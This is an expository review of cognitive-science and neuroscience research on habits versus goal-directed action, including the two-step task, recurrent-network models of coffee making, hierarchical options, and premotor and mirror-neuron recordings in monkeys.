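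The switch to stored values after long training depends on the assumption that each step of planning adds error. Without it, planning would remain more accurate throughout training. The theory makes testable predictions, for example that unexpected changes in a task should favour planning and that a demanding second task should favour stored values. It may also help explain why overtraining has so rarely produced habits in people, since the snack experiments used two keys and two snacks, a kind of task in which the theory predicts that planning will persist.

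On this view, both controllers select actions to gain the same rewards, so a habit is not an irrational impulse that interferes with reason. The brain may combine the two within one decision by planning a few steps ahead and using stored values to estimate the rewards after that.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives only one or a few results per person. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed what is now called the *two-step task* to measure both kinds of control on every trial. Seventeen people completed 201 trials each. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a pink screen on 70% of trials and to a blue one on 30%, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

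Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A person using simple model-free control becomes more likely to choose A again, because money followed it. A planner instead concludes that blue has become more attractive and that B is the better way to get there. A win that raises the estimated chance of a payoff on blue by 10 percentage points adds 3 points to the planner's value for A and 7 to its value for B.

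After a rare transition without a win, the predictions reverse. The model-free learner turns away from A, and the planner stays with it because blue now looks worse. Repeating rewarded first choices whatever the transition is therefore the sign of model-free control, while under model-based control a reward that follows a rare transition makes people less likely to repeat their first choice.

Participants showed both. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the transition also mattered. The team then fitted a model that mixed the values from the two methods:

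Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The median w was 0.39, so model-free values had somewhat more influence than model-based ones. People also differed. The effect of reward was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 and the model-based effect was clearly positive in ten, but only seven showed both.

The participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, reflected model-based values as well as the model-free prediction errors that researchers had assumed it reflects. It reflected model-based values more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. This makes it doubtful that the brain has a wholly separate model-free learner, even though the two strategies are separate in the equations.

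### Other ways to get the same pattern

Someone can produce the model-based signature without planning by treating what happened on the last trial as part of the current state. After a win on blue, B usually earns more reward than A, because B usually leads to blue and blue is probably still good. Model-free learning can therefore store a higher value for B in the state "I won on blue last time", and a different preference for "I lost on blue last time". The person will then choose B after a win on blue, whichever symbol led to it, without using the transition probabilities. Such rules take many trials to learn, so they are a greater concern in long experiments. Participants in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, for example, completed 500 trials of a modified version of the task.

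A successor representation also produces the model-based signature. The transition probabilities never change, so its stored expectations about which screen follows which symbol remain correct.

Planners can look model-free too. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers a person who plans whole sequences, such as "left, then left again", and records only whether each one ended in a reward. A win makes that sequence seem more likely to lead to reward, whether the transition was common or rare. The person's choices therefore show the model-free signature, even though they are based on a model of what each sequence leads to. Simulations show that mistaking this planning for model-free choice depends on the planner treating every win as the same "reward" state.

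Misunderstanding the task can have a similar effect. Someone might believe that the first symbol affects the chance of winning directly, and not only through the screen it leads to. After a rare transition and a win, this person has a reason to choose the same symbol again. If they also take the transitions into account, their choices will mix the two signatures, even though they are planning the whole time with a false model of the task.

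Participants also have little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not improve performance in the original task. The chance of winning on any option stays between 25% and 75%. Even if the best option on blue wins 75% of the time and the best on pink wins 25%, choosing B instead of A raises the chance of winning only from 40% to 60%, and the gap is usually much smaller. A person with a low w may therefore have been able to plan but not found it worthwhile.

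### Habits that store no values

Model-free control became the standard account of habit because both are insensitive to devaluation, but it differs from habit as Clark Hull described it. A model-free rat does not know that pressing brings a pellet. It presses because its estimate of the expected reward is high. Habits in Hull's theory contained no such estimate.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) argued that habits store no values. In their account, repeating an action in a situation is enough to strengthen the habit, as in the formula for H. Rewards contribute only by leading a goal-directed controller to keep choosing the action.

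Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, adapted this account for simulated characters whose choices come from a language model. Each possible action gets a score:

U = w₁Q + w₂H

Q is the value, from 0 to 1, that a goal-directed controller assigns to the action, and H is the strength of the habit. The two weights add up to 1. The character takes the action with the highest score.

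The formula shows how the same habit can either control the overtrained rat's behaviour or stay hidden. Suppose pressing has a Q of 0, because the pellet is now worthless, and an H of 0.995. Grooming has a Q of 0.3 and an H of 0. With equal weights on Q and H, pressing scores about 0.50 and grooming 0.15, so the rat presses. If the weight on habit drops to 0.2, pressing scores about 0.20 and grooming 0.24, so the rat grooms.

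If repetition alone builds habits, the brain needs a signal that tracks actions regardless of reward. The term 1 − H in the formula is such a signal. It is large when an action is unexpected in a situation and shrinks as the action becomes routine. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, call this signal an *action prediction error* and report finding it in mice.

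The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. The team measured the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger best known for signalling reward prediction errors, in the tail (rear end) of the striatum. Dopamine rose there when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as the mouse learned the task, and changes in the speed and angle of its movements did not account for the decline. The response was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound, and it grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference. In the ventral striatum, dopamine did follow reward prediction errors.

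The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain. The stimulation did not push the mouse to that side on the same trial, so it affected learning and not the movement under way. It had no effect when it came with the outcome of the choice. Mice also did not seek out or avoid a place where they received it, whereas a reward would probably have attracted them.

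Simulations showed why a brain would need both signals. A learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random, because it repeated whatever it had done before. Adding the same signal to a learner that used rewards sped up learning once choices had become consistent. Consistent with this, silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect on the mice early in training, but disrupted their choices more and more after they had passed about 65% correct.

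This is strong evidence for a teaching signal that does not depend on value, but weaker evidence that the signal creates habits. In the models, associations built this way persist after devaluation. Showing the same in mice would require a devaluation test in animals whose choices depend on the tail of the striatum. The result may also not extend to the dorsolateral striatum, the region on which habits depended in the lever experiments with rats and mice, because the team found dopamine responses to reward in the rear part of that region, just in front of the tail.

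Some other dopamine signals, like action prediction errors, don't depend on value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in two other parts of the rat striatum tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. A successor representation needs errors of this kind, because it learns which states follow which before any of them has value. It is therefore hard to tell from dopamine activity alone which algorithm an animal is using.

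### Is "goal-directed" the same as "model-based"?

A choice is "goal-directed" if it depends on an expected outcome and that outcome's current worth, whereas "model-based" describes how the agent computes the choice. Many researchers treat the two terms as equivalent. Daw, Niv and Dayan, for instance, took sensitivity to devaluation, the mark of goal-directed behaviour, as a sign that the animal was searching through a model.

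A choice can be goal-directed without being model-based. The rat with a successor representation has learned that pressing leads to a pellet, and it stops pressing when pellets lose their value, so it meets both of Dickinson's criteria. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* seems too strict in calling such behaviour "not fully goal-directed" on the grounds that it adapts poorly when the transitions change. If the rat keeps pressing after the pellets have moved to the right hatch, it is acting on an outdated belief about what the lever does, but it is still pressing for a pellet.

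A choice can also be model-based without depending on a particular outcome. The person who plans whole sequences but records only "reward" or "no reward" is using a model. If two foods both counted as "reward", filling up on one would not change this person's choices between sequences, so a devaluation test would classify those choices as habitual. The two-step task cannot detect this because its outcome is always money and the money never loses its value. A high w shows that the person's choices depended on the transition probabilities, but not that the person would stop if the outcome became worthless.

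"Model-free" and "habitual" are not equivalent either, if Miller and his colleagues are right. A cue can also trigger an action that still depends on the value of its outcome. Eder and colleagues had 41 people play stockbrokers who earned three invented currencies by pressing buttons. Separately, the players learned which company traded in which currency. Seeing a company's emblem then made them press more for its currency, although they had never practised pressing in response to it. After the players were told that one currency had become worthless, the emblem of the company that traded in it lost this effect.

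## How goals and steps are organised in a sequence of actions

A rat at a lever makes one choice, but someone making a cup of instant coffee makes dozens. Nearly all the steps, such as tearing open a sugar packet, are worthless by themselves. The person has to keep the steps in order, and psychologists disagree about whether this requires a representation of what each step is for.

### Why a chain of responses is not enough

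The simplest theory is that actions form a chain, in which each one triggers the next. The psychologist Karl Lashley (1951) objected that the same action occurs in many places and must be followed by a different action in each.

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, break coffee making into 37 steps. In one version, the maker stirs after adding the coffee and again after adding the sugar. After each stir, the maker is holding a spoon and looking at a cup of brown liquid, which looks the same both times because the sugar has dissolved. The next step is to look for the sugar the first time and for the cream the second time, so a rule that uses only the last action and the current view can't get both steps right.

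Lashley concluded that the agent must also represent the wider sequence, in what psychologists call a *schema*. His argument doesn't show that the agent represents a goal, though, because the maker could also use a record of the steps already taken to work out what to do after stirring.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) proposed a unit of behaviour that contains a goal. It tests whether some condition holds, acts if it does not, tests again, and stops once the condition is met. They called it a TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". For example, someone making coffee tastes it, adds sugar if it is not sweet enough, and tastes it again. Adding sugar contains a smaller unit of the same kind, in which the person checks whether there is sugar on the spoon and scoops some up if there is none. If a colleague has already sweetened the coffee, someone who works this way tastes it and adds no more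 sugar, while someone who follows a fixed list of steps sweetens it twice.

Their book defined a plan as a hierarchical process, so anyone with a plan had a hierarchy by definition. *Everyday robotic action* objects that people can describe an action as a hierarchy even if nothing in the mind is organised that way. Flexibility in the order of steps may be more informative. According to *The Forms and Structures of Chimpanzee Algae Fishing*, researchers have seen signs of planning in animals that vary the order of their steps and adjust later steps to suit earlier choices.

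### A model with goals built in

Cooper and Shallice (2000) wrote a computer model of coffee making in which schemas and goals alternate. The schema for making coffee leads to goals such as getting sugar into the coffee. That goal leads to two schemas, one for using a packet and one for using a bowl. These lead to simple actions such as picking up and pouring.

A schema's activation rises when a schema above it is active or suitable objects are in view. Competing schemas inhibit one another, and the most active one is selected. A schema gets no activation from above until the steps that should come before it are complete. Weakening the influence from above made the model omit steps, and weakening the inhibition between competitors made it repeat steps.

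Botvinick and Plaut objected that Cooper and Shallice had put the hierarchy into their model by hand. They argued that a learner who had to build one would need to know where each subtask begins and ends before having learned the task. They also objected that the model had no mechanism for detecting when a step was complete, and that its programmers had just stipulated that it would do so.

Subtasks that depend on context pose a further problem. Suppose a waiter has three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two. A single schema for adding sugar cannot vary the amount, and separate schemas capture almost nothing that the routines have in common.

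### A network with no goal units

The alternative was a *recurrent* neural network, which feeds its own previous activity back into itself. Its input units describe the object it is looking at and the object it is holding. They connect to 50 hidden units, which connect to 19 output units, one for each action. Some actions change things, such as "pour", and others only shift the gaze, such as "look at the spoon". The activity h of the hidden units at step t is

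h(t) = f(W x(t) + U h(t − 1))

Here x(t) is the current input, W and U are tables of adjustable weights, and f squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The term U h(t − 1) is the network's only memory.

The network learned four versions of coffee making and two of tea making. The coffee versions differed in whether sugar was added before or after cream, and whether it came from a packet or a bowl. At every step the network produced an action, and a learning rule adjusted the weights to bring that action closer to the correct one. Training also included 267 single-step examples of what a person can physically do with the objects, such as putting down an object only when holding it. After 20,000 passes through this material, the network ran by itself. Each action changed a simulated kitchen, which in turn changed the network's next input.

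The network made no mistakes in 300 runs. In 200 of them, it received an instruction to make coffee or tea only at the first step. In the other 100, it received no instruction and made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. A retrained version also learned the waiter's three recipes. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* used Cooper and Shallice's independent reconstruction of the network, and all 12 trained copies could reproduce the six sequences.

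The pattern of activity across the network's hidden units depends on the task, although no single unit stands for "making tea". The steps for adding sugar from a packet are identical in coffee and tea making, and the network goes through similar patterns of activity in both, with a slight shift between them. The activity also shifts slightly depending on whether the sugar has already been added.

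Botvinick and Plaut also showed that the network uses this information. They held the input at the end of the sugar subtask constant and gradually changed the hidden activity from its tea pattern to its coffee pattern. The network's preferred action changed from putting the spoon down, the correct step for tea, to looking for the cream, the correct step for coffee. This intervention shows that the network represents which task it is doing, even though no single unit does so. (Plans in some trained game-playing networks are similarly spread over many units.) But the network represents its place in a learned sequence and has nothing that corresponds to wanting the coffee to be sweet, so it would go on adding sugar even if sweetness lost its value.

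### Slips

People make characteristic mistakes in familiar routines. William James described absent-minded people who went to the bedroom to dress for dinner, but took off one garment after another and got into bed. Such slips tend to occur when someone is distracted, at points where one subtask ends and another could begin. They usually consist of actions that are performed correctly but don't belong at that point in the routine.

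Botvinick and Plaut imitated distraction by adding random noise to the network's hidden activity after each step. With a little noise, the network made mistakes mainly at the transitions between subtasks. It added sugar twice, left the sugar out, or put cream in tea, but it usually carried out each subtask correctly. Heavier noise disrupted the subtasks themselves, as happens in some patients with brain damage.

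The network was also more likely to slip into the task it had been trained on more. The odds of putting cream in tea were 0.15 after training with five times as much coffee making as tea making, 0.07 after equal amounts, and 0.02 with the proportions reversed.

The timing of a distraction also mattered. The model's hidden patterns for "sugar already in" and "no sugar yet" are most alike in the middle of adding cream, when the difference doesn't affect what to do next. A burst of noise at that point often led to a mistake at the next transition, but the same noise near the end of the subtask caused none. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) had people make coffee over and over, and found that these people also made more mistakes after interruptions in the middle of a subtask. The model predicted this pattern before anyone had looked for it, which is much better evidence than matching known errors.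 But the result mainly supports the idea that memory for completed steps becomes less distinct when it isn't in use, and a model with explicit goals could have that kind of memory too.

### The dispute of 2006

If the network is correct, goals and schemas are convenient descriptions of routine behaviour and don't cause it. Cooper and Shallice (2006) rejected this view in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, arguing that the network couldn't account for the flexibility of human action.

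One of their objections is that the network has learned to use both the sugar packet and the sugar bowl, but nothing in it marks the two routines as interchangeable. In their own model the packet and the bowl are two means to one goal, so the model can use the bowl if there is no packet. Another objection concerns order. Coffee, sugar and cream can go into the cup in six orders, and with two sources of sugar that makes 12 sequences. The network was trained on only four of these. A model that has three separate goals can produce all 12 without having practised each one.

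*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also called the way the network learns implausible and criticised the network for not explaining why human behaviour is directed at goals.

In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, their reply to critics, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) argued that the critics had mistaken superficial details of one program for flaws in the theory and had underestimated what recurrent networks can do. *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model* independently supports the second point. It describes a robot whose network had some units that changed quickly and others that changed slowly. With practice, the robot divided its movements into reusable pieces and combined them into new sequences without being given explicit subgoals.

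In *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) criticised Botvinick and Plaut for answering the objections with a series of changes to the network without examining how those changes might interact.

By then the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013) point out in *The Goal Circuit Model* that Botvinick and Plaut accepted in their reply that a habit system and a goal-directed system interact to control action. Botvinick and Plaut's network was a model of the habit system. This left open whether routine behaviour needs goals of its own, and how a goal can influence a routine that can run without one.

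Cooper and colleagues compare the two systems to a horse and its rider. The horse does the walking and can find its own way home, while the rider steers at unfamiliar crossings. In their model, the recurrent network receives goals as an extra input and also predicts which goals come next. Ordinary training would strengthen the connections from the goals, making the routine depend on them more with practice when it should depend on them less, so adding the input alone would not have worked. The finished model reproduces important features of the original network's performance, but it also withstands noise and can take instructions through its goal units.

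In this report's terms, a unit labelled "goal" can identify a process rather than an outcome. The coffee-and-tea network in *ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior* has four goal units, one for each sequence it can perform.

### What would decide it

Researchers could train people and networks on three of the four coffee sequences, then ask for the fourth. For example, the training could include adding sugar from the packet before and after the cream, but from the bowl only before it. An agent that represents "sugar in the coffee" as one goal with two means should have no trouble using the bowl after the cream. An agent that has learned only sequences may fail or revert to one it knows.

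People would very probably succeed, and the two experiments in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* found that they readily adapt routine procedures to new circumstances. But both sides would expect this of someone who is paying attention, because the goal-directed system can intervene. A more informative test would have people swap the bowl for the packet while distracted, or with too little time to think, as in the forced-response experiments on habit. If they still succeed, the routine itself must be organised around the goal.

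Researchers could settle the question for a network by intervening on its activity. They would look for a pattern common to both ways of adding sugar, change it to the pattern for "already sweet", and see whether the network now skips the sugar whichever container is in front of it. In animals, they could start with recordings of neurons that track progress towards a goal.

### Options

Computer scientists had a practical reason to want hierarchies, since planning a long task one small step at a time is very expensive. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced *options*, which let a reinforcement learner treat a whole course of action as a single choice. An option has three parts:

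- a set of states in which it can start, I
- a policy π, which the agent follows while the option runs
- a termination rule β(s), which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching state s

"Add sugar" could start whenever sugar and a cup are within reach, and end with probability 1 once the sugar is in. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step. If an option o takes k steps and ends in state s′, its value is

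Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the state in which it ends.

A cook is standing by the kettle in a kitchen, and the jar of coffee is in the pantry, ten steps away. The only doorway between the rooms is halfway. If the cook can move in four directions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of ten moves. Planning to the doorway first and then from there to the jar reduces the number to 2 × 4⁵, or 2,048. This doesn't lengthen the walk, because every route from the kitchen to the pantry passes through the doorway. Splitting the journey at a corner of the kitchen would also shorten the search, but it could make the walk longer.

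The doorway is also useful for other errands. If each room has 25 squares, there are 625 possible journeys from a square in the kitchen to a square in the pantry. A cook who knows one route from each kitchen square to the doorway and one from the doorway to each pantry square knows only 50 routes, but can combine them to make any of these journeys.

Options can also speed up learning. If finding the jar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the value at the doorway, five steps from the jar, is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A learner with an option for going to the doorway can then update the value of that option at the kettle in a single step, to 0.9⁵ × 0.66, or about 0.39. A Q-learner that updates one step at a time has to pass the value back through each square in between. But a badly chosen option can slow learning. If someone moves the jar into the kitchen, a cook who keeps trying the doorway first will walk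 away from the jar.

An option can be described by its goal, such as "go to the doorway", even if the agent carries it out entirely by habit. The option's policy might just store a move for each square, without representing the doorway as something to reach. The agent could plan which option to take and then carry it out without planning, so this is one way goal-directed and habitual control can both contribute to the same action.

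### Do people choose such subgoals?

A detour is better evidence of a subgoal than a step the route requires. Anyone going to the pantry has to walk through the doorway, so watching someone do it doesn't show whether reaching the doorway was a subgoal. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, showed 29 people the routes of workers who collected items in a warehouse. The participants could tell that an item was a subgoal when workers went out of their way for it. They could also identify subgoals when every route was efficient, if the workers passed the same items too consistently for coincidence.

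*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes how a subgoal changes which differences matter to the agent. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all routes there as equivalent, but if they also want a coffee on the way, they have to distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that don't.

Researchers have mostly studied which subgoals people choose for themselves by asking them. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway and colleagues (2014) had people learn which places in an imaginary town were next to each other. The participants then had to pick a site for a bus stop, and they favoured places that, like the doorway, linked one part of the town to another.

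This is easy in a town with two obvious halves, where many theories of subgoals predict the same answer. Correa and colleagues (2023), in *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost*, therefore tested 806 people on 30 randomly chosen networks of places. A theory in which subgoals make planning easier without making the route much worse fitted people's choices better than two rival theories. A simpler rule, choosing the place that lies on the largest share of shortest routes between other places, fitted them better still. People may use this rule as a shortcut, since working out the best subgoal exactly could take more effort than the subgoal saves. Both studies relied largely on what people said they would choose, and someone who names a good halfway point when asked may not use one when simply walking.

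### How people describe what they are doing

People also differ in which link of the chain they name when they say what they are doing. The same person may be moving a spoon, making coffee or getting ready for work. Vallacher and Wegner (1987), in *What Do People Think They're Doing?*, called these descriptions *identities* of the action. Identities at a low level say how the person acts, and those at a high level say why or with what effect. Their *action identification theory* has three principles:

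1. People keep an action going by reference to the identity that is uppermost in their mind.
2. When a lower and a higher identity are both available, the higher one tends to take over.
3. When people can't keep the action going under its current identity, a lower one tends to take over.

Someone who has made coffee many times would therefore probably think of making it as waking themselves up. If the lid of the jar stuck, they would probably start to think of what they were doing as turning a lid.

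In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) tested this by having people drink coffee from either a normal cup or an unwieldy one that weighed about half a kilogram. The drinkers then rated how well 30 descriptions fitted what they had done. Those with the unwieldy cup gave relatively higher ratings to descriptions such as "swallowing" and "lifting a cup to my lips".

The experimenters also suggested to the drinkers that coffee makes people either seek stimulation or avoid it, and then let them adjust the volume of music. People who had used the awkward cup were more likely to follow the suggestion. Vallacher and Wegner proposed that a person who is thinking about details is ready to accept any larger meaning suggested to them.

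The ratings fit the third principle, but people may also mention lifting a half-kilogram cup because its strangeness caught their attention. We also can't tell from ratings made afterwards what guided the hand, since a drinker who chooses "getting my caffeine" still had to control the grip and tilt of the cup.

In a later experiment that measured performance as well as descriptions, Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989) had people read a speech aloud to an audience that they believed would be easy or hard to persuade. When they expected an easy audience, speakers who had been thinking about the speech's purpose stumbled less than those who had been thinking about details of delivery, but they stumbled more when they expected a hard one. Whether it helps more to think about an action's purpose or its details evidently depends on how hard the action is.

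Much later research has used a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. For each of 25 actions, respondents choose whether a low-level or a high-level description fits better. For making a list, the options are "writing things down" and "getting organized". Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021) used the questionnaire in a large preregistered experiment in which people imagined acting either the next day or a year later. Those who imagined acting a year later chose more high-level descriptions, with a modest standardised difference of 0.28. This supports the idea that the level at which people describe actions changes with circumstances, but it doesn't test whether difficulty leads to lower-level descriptions, as the awkward cup seemed to do.

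Thinking of several steps as one task may also change how people carry them out. *We do as we construe* reports signs of hierarchical control even when the task did not determine the steps or their order. The schema model of coffee making cannot explain this, because its higher units work by activating particular lower ones. People seem able to represent the task as a unit first and add the steps as they go.

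## What neurons encode: outcomes, movements and progress

Experiments on behaviour alone have not settled whether a practised routine is organised around its goals. Recordings from neurons offer more direct evidence. A neuron sends out electrical pulses, or *fires*, at a rate that changes over time, and neuroscientists say that it *encodes* something if its firing rate depends on that thing. They can therefore use the design of the cross maze to test whether the firing depends on the outcome or the movement.

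### Pliers that close when the hand opens

Umiltà and colleagues (2008) trained macaque monkeys to pick up food with ordinary pliers, whose tips close when the hand closes, and with reversed pliers, whose tips close when the hand opens. The monkey gets the food with either tool, but its fingers move in opposite directions.

A neuron that encodes the outcome should fire as the tips close on the food, whichever pliers the monkey uses. A neuron that encodes closing the hand should also fire then with the ordinary pliers, but earlier with the reversed pliers, when the monkey closes its hand to open the tips.

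In area F5, part of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, firing did not differ between the two kinds of pliers, as Steinhorst and Funke (2014) recount in *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding*. Area F1, the primary motor cortex, connects directly to the spinal neurons that drive the muscles. Even there, some neurons followed the closing of the tips rather than the movements of the hand, while others followed the hand, according to *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*.

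The closing of the tips is also a movement, though of the tool. Using pliers separates this movement from the movement of the fingers, but not from getting the food. *Grasping actions and social interaction* (Rozzi and Coudé, 2015) reports that a typical F5 hand neuron fires when a monkey moves its fingers to take hold of an object, but not when it makes similar movements to scratch. F5 neurons can also fire whether the monkey takes the object with its right hand, left hand or mouth. These neurons seem to encode taking hold of something. Yet many F5 neurons fire only for a particular grip, such as a pinch or a whole-hand grasp, so the area carries information about both the result and how the monkey achieves it.

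### The same grasp for eating and for placing

Fogassi (2005), in *Parietal Lobe*, recorded 165 neurons that fired during grasping in the inferior parietal lobule, a region with direct connections to the premotor cortex. A monkey either grasped a piece of food and ate it, or grasped an object, put it in a container and then received food as a reward. About two-thirds of the neurons fired at different rates during the grasp depending on what the monkey did next. One fired strongly before eating and hardly at all before placing, while another did the reverse.

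The two conditions differed in more than their purpose, so Fogassi's team ran several controls. They had the monkeys place pieces of food instead of objects, in return for a food they liked better, and all 28 neurons tested kept their pattern. They also used a device to vary how tightly the object was held, and so how much force the monkey needed, which made no difference to the 12 neurons tested.

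Speed was harder to rule out, because the monkey's wrist reached a top speed of 68.4 centimetres per second when it grasped food to eat, but only 62.8 when it grasped something to put in a container beside the food. The team therefore moved the container close to the monkey's mouth, and the wrist then reached 74.8 centimetres per second. If the neurons that fired most before eating were responding to a fast reach, they should have fired even more in this condition, but all 14 fired less than they did before eating. The four neurons that had fired most before placing still did so.

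Bonini, Rozzi and colleagues (2010) repeated the comparison in *Ventral Premotor and Inferior Parietal Cortices Make Distinct Contribution to Action Organization*. Their monkeys had to pinch the same food out of a narrow groove, and eating and placing trials came in mixed order. Some neurons in F5 also fired differently depending on what the monkey would do with the food, but the parietal neurons seemed to contribute more to organising the action.

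These neurons evidently carry information about more than the grasp. But the monkeys placed things in the container to get food, so both actions served the same final outcome. In Anscombe's terms, the neurons distinguish a middle link of the chain. Bonini (2012) also reports that the neurons' selectivity for eating or placing did not change with how rewarding the food was, so it does not seem to reflect the outcome's value.

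Neurons that encode only the sequence of steps could produce the same firing pattern. Fogassi's team suggested that the neurons form chains in which each act makes the next one easier to perform. In their account, a grasp that leads to the mouth and a grasp that leads to the container belong to different chains. Similarly, Botvinick and Plaut's network had no goals, but its activity during the steps for adding sugar differed slightly between coffee and tea. To show that a neuron encodes eating as an outcome, and not just "grasp, then bring to mouth", an experimenter would have to vary the steps between grasping and eating.

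### Mirror neurons

In 1992, researchers found that some F5 neurons, which they later named *mirror neurons*, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform one. In *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (1996), Gallese and his colleagues reported that for about 30% of mirror neurons, the seen and performed actions that made them fire matched closely, down to the type of grip. They proposed that the neurons match what the monkey sees to what it can do, and that this might help it recognise actions.

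Fogassi's team extended the idea to intentions. They tested 41 parietal mirror neurons while a monkey watched an experimenter grasp something and then either eat it or place it in a container. During the grasp, about three-quarters of the neurons fired differently depending on what the experimenter would do next. The team also compared watching with acting in 19 neurons, and 16 of them fired more for the same purpose whether the monkey watched or acted. The team concluded that such neurons let the observer understand why someone is grasping.

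The firing could reflect an expectation based on the scene, rather than anything the monkey read from the movement of the hand. In the version by Bonini and colleagues, the container was on the table only during placing trials, and they note that its presence, along with the type of object, allowed the monkey to predict the next act.

Steinhorst and Funke trace how the claim about understanding changed as objections came in. According to the first version, an observer understands an action by activating their own motor representation of it. But rhesus monkeys, which cannot throw, respond appropriately when they see someone throw. Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia (2010) later proposed that the observer matches the goal instead of the movement.

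*Responses of mirror neurons in area F5 to hand and tool grasping* offers some support for this second version. Nearly all the neurons that responded to the sight of a hand grasping something also responded to the sight of pliers grasping it, and many responded to the sight of someone spearing an object with a stick. But the responses to pliers and sticks were weaker and later, so the firing also depended on how closely the action resembled a grasp by hand.

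The goal version also has a counterexample, since people understand that a dog is barking even though watching it does not activate the human areas thought to contain mirror neurons. Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia replied that this is only "visual labelling", and that mirror neurons provide a deeper understanding "from the inside". Steinhorst and Funke object that this reply makes the claim true by definition. In the experiments they reviewed, researchers measured how neurons fired and inferred that the monkey had understood, without testing whether it had.

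### Do seen and performed actions share a code?

If a monkey represents an action it sees as though it were performing it, the firing pattern that distinguishes one performed action from another should also distinguish those actions when the monkey watches them. In the study by Gallese and his colleagues, over 90% of mirror neurons seemed to respond to the same or broadly similar actions whether the monkey performed or watched them. But the researchers recorded only whether a neuron responded to each action, not how strongly.

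Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023), in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor*, compared neurons' firing rates when monkeys performed actions in one block of trials and watched a person perform them in another. Three objects on a turntable looked identical, but a monkey could only lift the first, twist the second and shift the third sideways. A coloured light indicated which action was possible. Of 240 neurons recorded in F5, 177 met the criteria for mirror neurons.

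The team divided each action into 12 short intervals, which gave 2,124 combinations of neuron and interval. In 458 of these, the firing distinguished between the actions the monkey was watching. The researchers then tested in three ways whether the neuron used the same code when the monkey acted:

| Test for a shared code | Combinations that passed, out of 458 | More than chance predicts? |
|---|---|---|
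| Each action produces the same firing rate in both conditions | 28 (6%) | No |
| The same action produces the highest or lowest rate in both | 84 (18%) | Yes |
| A model trained on performed actions identifies seen ones | 64 (14%) | Yes |

Even the neurons that passed usually did so only briefly and used a different code at other times.

Brains presumably rely on many neurons at once, so the team also trained models on all 177 together. A model trained on activity during watching identified the seen action every time when the object reached its final position. Models trained on activity during performing identified at most 50 to 60% of the seen actions, compared with 33% for guessing. The two codes therefore overlap, but the neurons carry far more information about seen actions than their code for performed actions can explain.

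Part of the difference may come from where the monkey sat. It faced the person, so an object that the person shifted to their right moved to the monkey's left. A neuron that encodes the object's final position from the monkey's viewpoint would then fire differently in the two conditions.

Pomper and colleagues suggest that mirror neurons track the pursuit of a goal from the observer's point of view. They leave open whether the pursuit is the actor's or the observer's own. The watching monkey received water when the person succeeded, so it may have been following its own chance of reward. They propose an experiment in which only the actor's reward varies, in a way the observer can predict. If the neurons track the observer's own pursuit, the actor's expected reward should not affect their activity.

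### Movement structure in premotor cortex

Some firing that seems to depend on goals might instead reflect details of movement. People reach for the same object in slightly different ways depending on what they mean to do with it, and monkeys may too. The test with the container near the mouth ruled out wrist speed as the explanation for the parietal results, but reaches with similar wrist speeds can still differ in how the fingers open.

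Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues studied movement much more closely in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, published in June 2026. They recorded 433 neurons in the premotor cortex while monkeys grasped four objects, each with its own grip, and while they watched an experimenter do the same. Of these neurons, 285 were mirror neurons, and 240 of those had enough trials to analyse. The team also measured the position and speed of the index finger, thumb and wrist, and how far the hand was open.

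Only 67 of the 240 mirror neurons ranked the four grips in a similar order when the monkey watched and when it acted. Across the whole group of neurons, the ten activity patterns that best summarised watching captured 67% of the variation during watching, but only 27% during acting. The ten best patterns for acting captured 65% of the variation during acting and about a third during watching. Like Pomper's team, the team found that the codes for watching and acting partly overlap.

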